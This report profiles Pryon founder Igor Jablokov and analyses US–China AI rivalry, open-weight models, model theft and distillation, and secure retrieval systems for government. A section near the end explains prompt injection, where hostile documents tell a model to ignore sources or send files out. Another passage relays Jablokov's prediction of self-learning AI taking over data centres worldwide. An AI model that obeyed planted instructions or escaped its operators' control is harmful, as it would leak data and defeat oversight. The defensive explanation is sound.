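# Igor Jablokov on US–China AI competition, open models and national security

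## Who Igor Jablokov is and where he speaks about AI and security

Igor Jablokov founded Pryon, a Raleigh, North Carolina, company that sells businesses and government agencies AI for answering questions from their own documents. He has worked on speech and language software since his years at IBM, and he now also comments on AI as a matter of national security. He made his broadest statement on that subject on 14 February 2025, when he told Ian Krietzberg, host of the podcast *The Deep View: Conversations*, that people in his field are now "literally at nation-state level on the world stage."

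When Krietzberg asked how the field's priorities had changed, Jablokov said engineers of his generation had expected to spend their careers in a back room tending servers. He said AI has since spread into many industries and jobs, and into what he called great power competition (rivalry among the strongest states, which in Washington usually means the United States against China and Russia), so those engineers now have to ask what their work means for the American way of life and for US allies. He also raised the non-state threat of criminal cartels that use AI to sow distrust and commit cybercrime. In that answer he did not say which country is ahead, by what measure, or what Washington should do.

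### From IBM to Pryon

At IBM, Jablokov led a research team working on multimodal software, which people can talk to as well as type into. The team built early web browsers that responded to speech. He told Krietzberg that he left because IBM was not pursuing the field as aggressively as he wanted. According to *Igor Jablokov*, a biography from Penn State, where he studied computer engineering, he founded the speech-recognition company Yap in 2006, and Amazon bought it five years later for its AI technology. He founded Pryon in 2017.

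He was Pryon's chief executive for at least its first six years. *Founders Forum* (Brock Pierce, 2024), an interview for the University of North Carolina's innovation office, still gave him that title in January 2024. Krietzberg introduced him as chief executive in the February 2025 recording, but the episode's description, published on 25 March in The Deep View's *The five taboos that Silicon Valley broke* (2025), called him founder and chairman. Most later pages also call him chairman, so the change probably came in 2024 or early 2025.

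His standard biography makes larger claims. It describes Yap as Amazon's first AI-related acquisition, says Yap's inventions became the nucleus of Alexa, and credits his IBM team with designing the precursor to Watson, IBM's question-answering system. These claims appear in almost the same sentences in Aspen Security Forum's *Igor Jablokov* and NACD's *Igor Jablokov*, a speaker page from an association of company directors. The similar wording suggests that each organiser copied a single text, so the repetition adds no confirmation. Amazon did buy Yap, but the claims that it was Amazon's first AI-related acquisition and that its inventions became the nucleus of Alexa are best read as self-description.

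The most security-related part of Jablokov's background is two fellowships, the Eisenhower and the Truman National Security. Penn State and the Aspen page both describe their purpose as exploring what entrepreneurship and venture capital can do about geopolitical problems. *Igor Jablokov*, a profile from the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a policy research organisation in the Washington area, gives their subject as national security and geopolitical competition. It also lists him as a member of a council that advises North Carolina's governor and state agencies on AI. He is a founder who has thought about how private money and new companies serve the state, which is useful experience for judging why agencies struggle to buy software but less useful for judging Chinese laboratories.

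### What he has said, and where

Jablokov's public record on AI consists mostly of interviews. The earliest of those below is Semafor's *The web as we know it ended in 2022*, from June 2023, and Leaders Magazine's *An AI Knowledge Platform* came a month later. The most recent is *AI, Trust, and the Cognitive Battlefield with Igor Jablokov* (2026), a podcast from the defense-software company Second Front. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Securing Trust in AI Technology* summarises a closed-door session where he spoke, and KMWorld's *Igor Jablokov* lists trade articles published under his name.

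| Date | Kind | Source | On China or open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | News interview | Semafor | A warning about chips from Taiwan; China not named |
| July 2023 | Magazine interview | Leaders Magazine | Nothing |
| January 2024 | University interview | Pierce | Nothing |
| February 2025 | Podcast | Krietzberg | Two passing remarks on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company |
| March 2026 | Podcast | Second Front | Neither subject in the published description |
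| Undated | Closed-door panel | Potomac Institute for Policy Studies | "Global AI competition", with no speaker named |
| Undated | Trade articles | KMWorld | Nothing; the listed articles concern Pryon's product |

Jablokov says very little about China in this material, and only in asides. One of his two remarks about DeepSeek concerns American companies' complaints that it copied from their models, and the other concerns whether a company can build a good model with less computing power. Neither gives a view on how the United States should deal with China.

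The panel summary covers the security of data centers for the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to science. Its highlights include the points that energy supply is a strategic bottleneck and that domestic production capacity is essential. But Jablokov shared the panel with Lucian Niemeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense, and the summary does not attribute any point to either man, so all of them may be Niemeyer's.

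Of Jablokov's own statements, the closest to a concrete strategic claim comes from his Semafor interview. Asked what kept him up at night, he said all of AI depends on accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, that come from a single place, Taiwan. He compared the situation to holding a snow globe that a bully wants, which will probably break in the struggle no matter who wins. He didn't name the bully, but the reference to China, which claims Taiwan, is clear. "All" is too strong, since factories elsewhere make some AI chips. His broader point is sounder, because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply to both sides, whoever won.

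In 2025, Jablokov told Krietzberg that if anyone creates something like synthetic life, it will most likely be a lone person in a garage rather than one of the trillion-dollar companies. It would start small, learn on its own and take over data centers around the world regardless of borders. This prediction fits poorly with his talk of nation-states, because if he is right, a national lead in chips or laboratories would matter little in the end. He supported the idea with an analogy to single-celled organisms and offered no evidence from AI research. He also granted that buying chips in bulk makes sense in the short and medium term.

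### Safety rules and the call to slow down

Jablokov has much more to say about how American companies behave. In the Leaders Magazine interview, he said that people in the field had spent decades developing rules and ethical methods, and that companies chasing market share had often ignored them. In his view, the lack of safeguards and oversight left many AI tools too risky for businesses to use in their central work. He gave three examples of harm, none involving a foreign government: a tool can expose a company's intellectual property without the user intending it, create legal trouble by producing work based on someone else's copyrighted or patented material, or spread misinformation.

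In the same article, the editors' note before the interview describes Jablokov as a believer in slowing AI deployment until principles and protections exist. In his own answers, he asks businesses and society to put reliability, security and trust first and warns of what AI can do without rules, but he does not call for a slowdown. The difference matters for a commentator on international rivalry because, if only American companies slowed down, the United States could lose time against China. He does not discuss that risk in the interview.

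By 2025 his tone on the pace of AI had changed, or at least no longer matched the editors' version of it. Krietzberg asked whether he would rather have AI back in obscurity. Jablokov answered that people have to deal with the situation as it is, and that the faster pace gives an opening to companies willing to do "the adulting of AI", by which he meant serving power plants, hospitals, ports and water treatment works. When Krietzberg raised fears that AI might threaten human existence, Jablokov replied with a long account of his childhood, career and investors, and never said how serious he thought the danger was.

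His criticism of the industry, on the other hand, had grown more detailed. He told Krietzberg that AI had advanced so quickly because companies broke five taboos:

- A non-profit turned itself into a for-profit company, after gathering resources that no commercial venture could have obtained. (He meant OpenAI, and mentioned Elon Musk's efforts to reverse the change.)
- Developers copied the internet wholesale without regard for copyright.
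- They released systems that they knew would state falsehoods.
- They let human reviewers, often in offshore contact centers, see material that users believed was private.
- They encouraged people to treat AI as all-knowing and to turn to it for mental health support, and some users killed themselves after what it told them.

Jablokov's list covers well-known disputes, but he uses some terms loosely. He calls the release of unreliable systems "the alignment problem", a phrase researchers normally use for the wider difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. He also ties the privacy complaint to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers. That method does not require raters to read every customer's conversations. Whether a stranger sees a confidential document depends on what the company does with its records,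 which a buyer can address in a contract.

Jablokov calls for regulation but expects his largest competitors to bend the rules. He told Semafor that Meta, Google and other large companies have good enough lobbyists to get the leeway they need. He thought they would accept some guardrails because large companies like regulation that keeps newcomers out. He counted Pryon among the newcomers, which already need a great deal of capital to start. He did not say in that interview what sort of rule would avoid this problem.

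### His stake in the argument

Pryon sells the kind of closed, secure system that Jablokov recommends. In the Leaders Magazine interview he said that all AI creators should follow the model of Pryon's technology, and the Potomac Institute's profile describes his systems as built to work across classified and unclassified platforms. His company stands to gain if agencies come to share his view of the risks. That is a good reason to check his claims against other evidence, though they may still be right, since people who sell security products often know a fair amount about the threats.

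Pryon also has a connection to J.D. Vance, now the US vice president. Jablokov told Krietzberg that Vance telephoned him in the company's early days and wanted to become its biggest investor and join its board. He paraphrased Vance as saying that somebody had to export values along with technology, though his recollection is the only evidence for that remark. Accountable.US's *Vice President Vance Retained Stake in a Venture Capital Fund* (2025) supports part of his account. It quotes a statement by Revolution, the investment firm that Vance joined in 2017, that he led its investment in Pryon. Vance apparently never joined Pryon's board, since Fortune (2024) reported that he served on only one board as a venture capitalist, that of AppHarvest, an indoor tomato grower. This is compatible with Jablokov's account, which described only what Vance wanted.

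### Open-weight and closed models

Much of the current argument about AI and China depends on the difference between open-weight and closed models. An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of code and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3, the leading example in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). Users can then alter the model and put it to any use, including cyberattacks, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* points out, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer of a closed model, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic sell, keeps the weights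 and has customers send requests to its service, so it can watch for misuse and cut a customer off.

Many people call open-weight models "open source", although in software that term traditionally covers more, including the material needed to rebuild the program. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, Ngor Luong (2026) uses "open source" for most Chinese labs' practice of publishing both their code and their weights.

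The word "closed" can mislead a reader of Jablokov's interviews. He told Leaders Magazine that Pryon's platform is "a closed system", meaning that it takes in only vetted information and shares it confidentially. This describes where an organisation's documents go, which is a separate matter from who holds the model's weights. An agency could build a closed system in his sense by running an open-weight model on its own machines, so that no document left the building. It could also use a closed model over the internet and send its documents to an outside company with every question. His preference for closed systems therefore does not show whether he thinks developers should publish their weights, and he never states a view on this in these interviews.

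## Competition with China, open models and stolen technology

Jablokov's most direct remarks about a Chinese AI company concern DeepSeek, whose AI service shook the American industry when it suddenly became popular in January 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Jablokov told Business North Carolina, a regional magazine, that this was "absolutely overstated". He said he would rather people studied such things quietly and worked out the risks and opportunities.

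In the same interview he accused DeepSeek of "the same stunt as OpenAI", by which he meant building a model out of creative people's work for the economic gain of a few. This is a complaint about creators' rights, and he makes it against an American company and a Chinese one alike. He does not accuse DeepSeek there of stealing American technology. (The article also reports that Vance sat on Pryon's board for two years, which contradicts Fortune's account of his board seats.)

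In his other interviews, Jablokov gives no view on whether developers should publish their models' weights, or on what Washington should do about model theft and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In AUS AI Hub's *Igor Jablokov, Pryon*, he lists leaks of intellectual property among some 20 ethical problems with AI, but he means leaks from training a model on a company's private information. Confino (2023), in *The founder who sold the startup that would become Amazon's Alexa*, reported his warning that if the largest companies keep concentrating power, eventually "there's only one source of technology". Supporters of open-weight models often make the same complaint, but Jablokov did not go on to recommend open release.

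### The case for protecting a US lead

The usual argument for guarding American AI against China has three premises, and Jablokov states none of them outright:

1. **A US lead in AI protects national security.** Jablokov comes nearest to this one when he describes AI as part of great power competition, but he does not say that being ahead is what keeps the country safe.
2. **Rivals shorten the lead by using American open-weight models, stealing closed ones and distilling them.** His complaint about DeepSeek concerns creators' work, which is a different matter.
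3. **Restricting release or tightening security would cost rivals more than it costs the United States.** He offers no view.

The argument therefore belongs to other people, and its merits don't depend on him.

Cyberattacks are the clearest reason to think a lead in AI protects anyone. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four English-speaking partners, warned that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A country that has the stronger model first can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before an attacker with an equal model looks for them. AI also has military uses. Palladium, a political magazine, reports that armed forces have used language models to choose targets in Iran.

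The protection depends on how well a country uses its head start. A better model in California does little for hospitals and water utilities that don't fix the flaws in their software. A lead over China also doesn't stop the criminal cartels that Jablokov worries about, because they can do plenty of damage with a year-old model.

### How a rival can copy an American model

The simplest route is to download an open-weight model, which is usually legal. Whoever downloads it gets a trained model without paying for the training. They can train it further on their own documents, remove its refusals of dangerous requests, and run it on machines the developer cannot monitor. They don't normally get the training data or all the know-how needed to build the next model. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, records analysts' concern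 that public weights could help adversaries advance their own AI.

Stealing a closed model gives the thief much the same thing as downloading an open one. The weights are files on the developer's servers, and once a thief copies them, the developer can never monitor how that copy is used. An intruder might break into the company's network, plant malicious code in software that its engineers use, or recruit an employee. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) discussed the likely thieves and their methods with a researcher who had studied the problem for a report by RAND, a policy research organisation. Stolen code and training methods may be worth more than weights in the long run, because they help the thief build a successor when the weights go out of date.

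A thief also needs hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold in memory. A stolen American model of similar size would be of little use without a good supply of chips.

A copier can distill a model without breaking into the developer's systems. The copier opens accounts with the developer's service, sends it a great many questions, and saves the answers. The copier then trains a second model, the "student", on the questions and answers. Training adjusts the student's weights so that, given the same question, it assigns a higher probability to each successive word of the original model's answer. After enough examples, the student can answer new questions with some of the original's skill. According to Palladium, the copier gets a close imitation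 for a fraction of the original training cost. But the copier needs a decent student to start with and has to repeat the process whenever the original improves.

Anthropic's *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), as summarised in Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory*, an online bibliography, attributes more than 16 million conversations, spread over more than 24,000 fake accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That averages roughly 670 conversations an account, which may not look very different from a busy customer's use. The figures are good evidence that Chinese companies tried to copy Anthropic's models on a large scale, but they don't measure how much of the resulting models' ability came from copying and how much from the companies' own research.

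Theft and distillation of closed models need different defences. Better data center security can stop a thief, but a distiller is a customer using the product roughly as intended, so the developer has to look for suspicious patterns, check identities or limit use. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies are asking Washington to regulate distillation by Chinese companies. Jablokov's comparison of DeepSeek with OpenAI is awkward for them, because companies that trained on other people's writing without permission now object when somebody trains on their models' output.

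### ChatBIT

In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Fortune reported that November that the tool was meant to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What*, the researchers started from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama and added their own parameters.

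The model was small and old. Fortune called it a year old, while a Just Security article on the case identified it as Llama 1, from early 2023. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters, though size is only a rough guide to ability.

TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications* reports that Meta's licence forbade military use and that the company distanced itself from the project. Neither made any practical difference, because Meta could not take back the copy, and an American company has little hope of enforcing a licence against researchers who work with the Chinese military.

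Analysts disagreed about how much this mattered. The Foundation for American Innovation article warned that America has no hope of keeping its lead if China's military can steal its best models, but also that badly designed regulation could give the lead away. Just Security argued that using such an old model posed no threat, since China had domestic models that matched and sometimes surpassed American ones.

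Just Security has the stronger argument on this case. The researchers did not take Meta's best model, and they violated a licence rather than hacking into a server. ChatBIT proves that a foreign military can adapt an American open-weight model for its own purposes and that a licence won't prevent it. Showing that open release narrowed the US lead would require evidence that ChatBIT did something Chinese models could not, and the reports contain none. The worry about theft makes more sense for the strongest closed models.

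### Chinese models in American companies

By 2026 American companies were also downloading Chinese models for free, as ChatBIT's makers had done with Meta's. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, estimated that Chinese models handled 30 percent of global AI workloads by the end of 2025. It also reported more than 700 million downloads of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's users include some of America's elite technology startups.

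Low prices explain part of this. Luong writes that when a model is widely used, developers improve and adapt it, and the improved versions attract more users. When she wrote in March 2026, people had published over 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

The combination of strong coding skills, open weights, low prices and a lack of guardrails in Chinese models has alarmed national security officials. By August 2026 Washington was weighing restrictions on these models, Just Security reported in an article on Kimi K3. Restrictions would deprive American companies of models that, as Brookings notes, they can customise to their own needs.

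The level of risk depends on how a company uses the model. Chinese developers also sell access over the internet at prices meant to undercut American competitors, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a June assessment of the security risks from Chinese AI. A customer that buys this service sends its questions to a company that Chinese law can oblige to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work, as War on the Rocks notes. A customer that downloads the weights and runs the model itself avoids that problem, but could still face slanted answers, a hidden weakness trained into the model, or dependence on a foreign supplier for the next version.

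People in the industry are less worried. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", a remark quoted in the same Just Security article on Kimi K3. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so he has an interest in their spread.

### How far ahead the United States is

The US lead in model ability is small and uneven. Axios reported that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 drew praise in June 2026 for matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning multi-step tasks that a model carries out by itself. In July, within a day of its release, Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for frontend coding (building the part of a program that users see). No Chinese model had done that before, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). James "Spider" Marks, a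 retired general, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the performance gap was narrowing rapidly.

Brookings says Chinese models have 90 percent of the capabilities of an American one. This figure is only a rough guide because capability has no agreed unit, and the missing 10 percent may include the skills that matter most for cyberattacks or research.

These comparisons probably understate the American position. When GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.8, Anthropic already had two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose release the Trump administration was still debating. Leaderboards cover only released models, and American laboratories hold back stronger ones. The July result is also out of date, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. The best Chinese open-weight models are probably some months behind the best American models on the market and further behind the unreleased ones.

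The American advantage is probably larger in computing power. Palladium describes a Chinese laboratory as having achieved its success with far fewer resources than its American rivals, but this is only indirect evidence, since resources include money and staff as well as chips.

Computing power matters to the argument about copying because downloads, theft and distillation transfer ability but not chips. A rival that copies an American model still has to run it, and a country with more computing power can run more copies and train the next model sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* makes this point in its title. The importance of computing power also makes Jablokov's worry about Taiwan, from Hoffman's 2023 interview for Semafor, more relevant to the US lead than anything he has said about DeepSeek, because a war there would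 threaten American computing power, which may be the country's largest advantage.

### What restriction would cost

Opponents of restriction say it would give China the market. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then speaking for Meta, predicted that one open standard for AI would spread through the world's infrastructure, manufacturing and finance, and that the standard would be China's if the United States blundered. Fortune likened the idea to Android, the phone software. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes open models, told Lawfare that if the United States cut off open technology, China would decouple and other countries would supply it instead. Just Security called limits on American open models potentially "disastrous" for national security.

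Chinese laboratories now have strong open-weight models of their own, so a ban on releasing American ones would deprive them of little unless the American models were clearly better. It would also give American companies that want a model they can run cheaply on their own machines even more reason to choose Qwen or Kimi. Supporters of controls can reply that China won much of this market without any American ban, because most leading US companies keep their best models closed to make money. They can also reply that a country gains little from setting the standard if doing so gives its main rival a tool for attacking it. Both replies have some force, but neither shows that restriction would hurt China more than the US.

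Protection against theft does much better on the same test. It costs the developer money and slows its engineers, but takes nothing away from customers. Measures against distillation fall in between, since identity checks and usage limits also annoy honest customers.

Beijing faces a similar problem. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly including a ban on public release, as The Wire China recounts. American companies that build on Chinese models therefore cannot count on the next version being free.

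Another objection is that the race makes AI less safe, because each side skips testing for fear of the other. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says the belief that China would win if America slowed down is "complete BS". The standard reply is that an American company can control only its own pace, and that a large lead gives it time to be careful. That reply works only if the leader uses some of that time for testing. Beijing's talks about holding back its own models give Graylin some support, since they suggest that China's government also sees danger in unlimited release. But a government can control who gets a model without slowing its development.

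### Slower deployment and the lead

The United States could deploy AI more slowly and still lead in ability and computing power, but it could fall behind in use and income. A company that tests a finished model for two months before release still has the model and the chips. It may even gain a little, because distillers can copy only a model they can query. However, customers who cannot get the American model may settle on a Chinese one, and Palladium notes that private investors, who look mainly to civilian demand, pay for new American models. A long enough delay would leave less money for the next model.

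In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 passed Fable 5 on the coding leaderboard less than four weeks after Axios described Washington's debate over how to release Fable 5. A lead of some months seems long enough to allow a few weeks of testing. But if American companies paused for a year, they would probably lose their lead in released models unless China slowed down too.

Jablokov, whom Leaders Magazine described in 2023 as a believer in slower deployment, does not address this trade-off in the interviews discussed here. He came closest in *Lessons from a Pioneer*, a podcast transcript from the same year, when the host asked whether regulation would stifle innovation. Jablokov didn't think so, and pointed out that people already rely on regulation for clean tap water and secure banking. The comparison is a fair answer to companies that want no rules, but a water utility, unlike an AI company, can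 stop to test its pipes without worrying that a foreign competitor will get ahead.

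## Secure AI for government and policy to keep a US lead

Jablokov has said far more about how an organisation should run AI than about how the United States should compete with China. In the interview with Krietzberg, he compared the developers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to makers of excellent aircraft engines, and asked, "Where's the rest of the plane?" He meant controls on who can see which document, connections to the software an organisation already uses, audit records and legal compliance. He also listed "zero trust", a security practice in which a network checks every user and device at each request, including those already inside it.

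He wants such systems to run almost anywhere. He told Krietzberg that more efficient software would eventually let people run AI on their own premises and regain their privacy. He told Business North Carolina that Pryon has to work both at the level of a nation-state and on a device the size of a thumb.

He also prefers to keep an organisation's documents outside the model and use the model only to handle language. He likened the alternative, training a model further on those documents, to turning cows into hamburgers, because the information ends up mixed into the model. His preference makes sense where secrecy matters, because once training has mixed a secret report into a model's weights, nobody can reliably remove it or restrict it to certain users. A document stored separately can have its own list of permitted readers, and its owner can correct or delete it.

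Jablokov told Krietzberg that his company "practically invented" this method, but the evidence for that is weak. Business North Carolina quotes Robbie Allen, a fellow entrepreneur, who dates the idea's introduction to 2020 and remembers Jablokov describing the basic concept early on. That doesn't show that Jablokov's company invented the method.

### How a retrieval-based system works

A retrieval-based system finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and has a model answer from them. It works in five steps:

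1. **Reading.** Staff choose the approved documents. Software extracts the text, including text in scans, and cuts it into short passages.
2. **Indexing.** The software turns each passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It stores each one with the document's title, date and page.
3. **Attaching access rights.** Each passage inherits the list of people who may open the original document.
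4. **Searching.** The software turns the user's question into an embedding too, and compares it with the passages that this user may see. A common measure treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The software keeps the highest-scoring passages.
5. **Answering.** The model receives the question and those passages, with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite them.

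Pryon's *Accurate and Speedy Data Retrieval* describes much the same process, with additions such as expanding a question with synonyms before the search.

The access check has to come before the model receives any text, because a model that has been given secret text may reveal part of it in an answer, even if instructed not to.

Jablokov gave Krietzberg an example of a simple question that is hard to answer: how many ice cream cones did we sell when it was 73 degrees out? The answer depends on whether a store manager or the chief executive is asking, whether sorbet counts, which period the question covers, and whether the company has a licence for the weather data, most of which a model alone can't determine.

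In an invented example of the access check, two analysts ask whether a supply ship that needs ten metres of water can enter a harbour. The index holds an unclassified 2023 port handbook, which gives the depth as twelve metres, and a Secret survey from last month, which found that silt had reduced it to nine. The first analyst has no Secret clearance, so the system searches only the handbook and returns the answer that the ship can enter, with a citation to the correct page. The second analyst has the clearance, so the model receives both passages and returns the answer that the ship would run aground.

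The system has kept the secret but given the first analyst a wrong answer with an accurate citation. It can't safely warn her that a newer document exists, because the warning would reveal something about the survey. Agencies have the same problem with paper files, though a fluent answer from a computer may make the analyst less likely to ask a colleague. In practice, an agency would probably also keep the survey on a separate Secret network so that one software error could not expose it.

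### What can still go wrong

Such a system reduces the risk of leaks, as long as the model runs on machines the organisation controls. It also makes answers easier to trace. Jablokov told Leaders Magazine that "full provenance to sources" avoids the "black box" problem of many AI models. Readers can open the cited page to check a source, but the model's own working remains as hard to inspect as before.

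Several kinds of error remain. If the system passes ten passages to the model and the crucial exception is in the eleventh, the model answers without it. An old manual left in the index can outrank its replacement. The model can also cite a real passage that doesn't support the sentence next to it. Readers discover this only by checking the citation, which is faster when it points to a single sentence.

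A hostile document is harder to deal with. An outsider can write instructions to the model into a report or an email, such as to ignore other sources or send files to a certain address. The model receives the document in the same stream of text as its legitimate instructions and cannot reliably tell them apart. The network security company Aviatrix cites the programmer Simon Willison's rule that an AI agent is open to data theft when it has private data, reads untrusted material and can communicate with the outside.

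An air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks, removes the last of those conditions. The planted text could still distort an answer, and if the software can send messages or move files within the network, the text could also make it pass material to colleagues who lack the right clearance. Buyers should therefore examine what such software can do as well as what it can read.

### Pryon's defense product and its accuracy

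Pryon's marketing closely follows Jablokov's list of requirements. Its *AI in Defense and Intelligence* advertises access rights for each document, sentence-level citations and "agentic workflows" for multi-step tasks. It says customers can install the product in a government cloud, on government-owned machines or on air-gapped systems, and it names the Defense Department as a customer. In FedScoop's *Pryon AI's Andy Port on secure, scalable federal AI*, a Pryon account executive said the platform was certified to IL5. The Pentagon's Impact Levels set how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be, and IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, so the certification does not by itself allow Secret work.

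Pryon also lists Game Warden among its deployment options. Game Warden belongs to Second Front, which interviewed Jablokov on its podcast in March 2026. In May, Second Front (2026) announced that it would extend the platform across a defense cloud's Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret systems. The podcast's host therefore works for a company that gains when firms like Pryon sell to the government. The interview is still worth considering, but it isn't an independent check on Pryon's product.

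In 2023 Jablokov told Leaders Magazine that the platform answered questions with "greater than 90 percent accuracy on day one". A later page, Pryon's *Future-proof your product with AI*, claims "95%+ recall, faithfulness, and relevance". Recall is the share of relevant passages that the search finds, faithfulness is whether the answer sticks to those passages, and relevance is whether it addresses the question. Pryon does not say there which documents and questions produced the figure. Booz Allen, a large government consultancy, named Pryon's work among ten emerging defense technologies in 2024, according to Business North Carolina, but no independent test of the product's accuracy appears to be public.

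The claims could well be true for tidy documents and ordinary questions. But an office that asks 500 questions a day would get up to 50 wrong answers at 90 percent accuracy and up to 25 at 95 percent, and the staff would not know which answers were wrong.

Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. *RAG Playground* (2024) compared three ways of searching, using the open-weight models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The best set-up passed 72.7 percent of the time on a test that combined several measures, and searching by both meaning and keyword worked better than searching by meaning alone. Those models are now old, so the score is a poor guide to current products and can't be compared with Pryon's figures.

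An agency would learn more from testing the product on its own files. Its staff could write 200 questions whose correct responses they know, including some that the files can't answer and some on which the files conflict. Even then the estimate would be rough, since 180 correct responses would put the true rate between about 85 and 93 percent.

### Models for air-gapped systems

An air-gapped user cannot send questions to OpenAI or Anthropic over the internet, so the model has to run on site. *OnPrem.LLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit for running models locally, notes that rules in defense, healthcare, finance and law often forbid outside AI services. Open-weight models solve this problem cheaply. Oracle's *Private Large Language Model Service* describes an air-gapped product that comes with an open-weight model and lets customers bring in another on a USB drive.

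Pryon appears to rely partly on such models. Pryon's *Safe and Secure Use of Generative AI in Your Enterprise* says its software works with "public, custom, and Pryon-developed" models, including GPT-4, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Elsewhere Pryon calls all four open source, but GPT-4 is closed. Pryon also says its own language models use less computing power than many competitors. The company doesn't specify which models it runs at air-gapped sites. They are probably its own models, open-weight ones, or both, since customers can't download GPT-4.

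This range of models is somewhat at odds with Jablokov's claim to Krietzberg that Pryon is one of the rare "full-stack" AI companies that build everything themselves, as Apple does with the iPhone. He said this approach gives the best accuracy, scale, security and speed. A customer who plugs in Llama gets a product that Pryon only partly built, so any advantage from Pryon's own design would have to come from the document reading and search.

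The needs of air-gapped users weaken the case for banning open release. CSIS argued that a varied supply of open models could help the Defense Department buy AI competitively and deploy it securely. If American companies stopped publishing weights, agencies could keep the copies they had, but these would become outdated, and the newer open-weight models would mostly be Chinese. An air gap would not remove the risk that those models give slanted answers or contain hidden weaknesses, and most commanders would be reluctant to defend using them before Congress.

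But an agency needs only a copy of a model, which the developer can supply without publishing the weights. A company could license a closed model and install it in a classified data center, though this would create one more place from which the weights could be stolen. Small contractors would probably struggle to get the same terms. The need to run models on air-gapped systems is therefore a good reason to keep capable models available to vetted users, but a much weaker reason to publish the most capable weights.

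### How he would have government adopt AI

Jablokov gave his fullest advice to government in July 2025, on a panel recorded in Aspen Security Forum's *Building the Arsenal of Innovation* (2025). The moderator asked what he would tell the defense secretary or his deputy. Jablokov said he would first ask what the mess hall's special soup was that day, then build an AI system to answer that question.

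Jablokov argued that an agency that starts with its most ambitious project will spend five years on requirements and debate, then receive something obsolete. He said a modest unclassified system can go into use quickly and collect data on how people use it, until some young leader or intern thinks of a better purpose for it. As trust grows, the agency can move the system to more sensitive work. The transcript lists the stages as "Aisle two, aisle four, five, six", but he almost certainly said "IL", for Impact Level. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk data, Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 covers Secret data.

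The Potomac Institute's profile of Jablokov describes, in the institute's own words, a similar principle that AI should stay under human control and gain authority only as it proves itself. Second Front's description of the March 2026 podcast lists government adoption as a topic but doesn't summarise what he said about it.

Starting with simple uses, such as answering questions about menus, is sensible because mistakes do little harm and staff learn what the software is bad at. But a system that answers a thousand of these questions correctly can still fail on intelligence reports, which contradict one another and may contain deliberate deception. It should be trusted with more serious work only if it does well in tests on the kind of documents used in that work.

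Moving up is also slow and expensive. Software needs an "authority to operate" at the right level before it can run on Defense Department networks. OpsLab, a small software company, estimated that reaching IL5 would cost it $1 million and take up to two years, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. The estimate comes from a customer story that promotes Game Warden as the faster route, so it may be too high. If it is roughly right, authorization could use up much of the time Jablokov hopes to save.

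### Which policies he supports

Governments have four main tools for strengthening a domestic AI industry. They can buy its products, pay for research and facilities, encourage private investors, or use export controls to limit what rivals can obtain. Jablokov clearly supports government purchasing and probably supports a form of public funding for research and facilities.

Jablokov told the Aspen audience that the largest technology companies, defense contractors and consultancies are like supermarkets, which can meet most needs, while smaller firms like his are like specialist bakeries, for customers who need something extra. He urged the government to buy from all of them so that, like an aircraft, it has backups for its backups, because in a war "every single one of those things are going to get popped". His own company would benefit, but his reasoning holds as long as the backups don't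 fail together. Three products that run in the same cloud, or on the same underlying model, offer much less protection than three independent ones.

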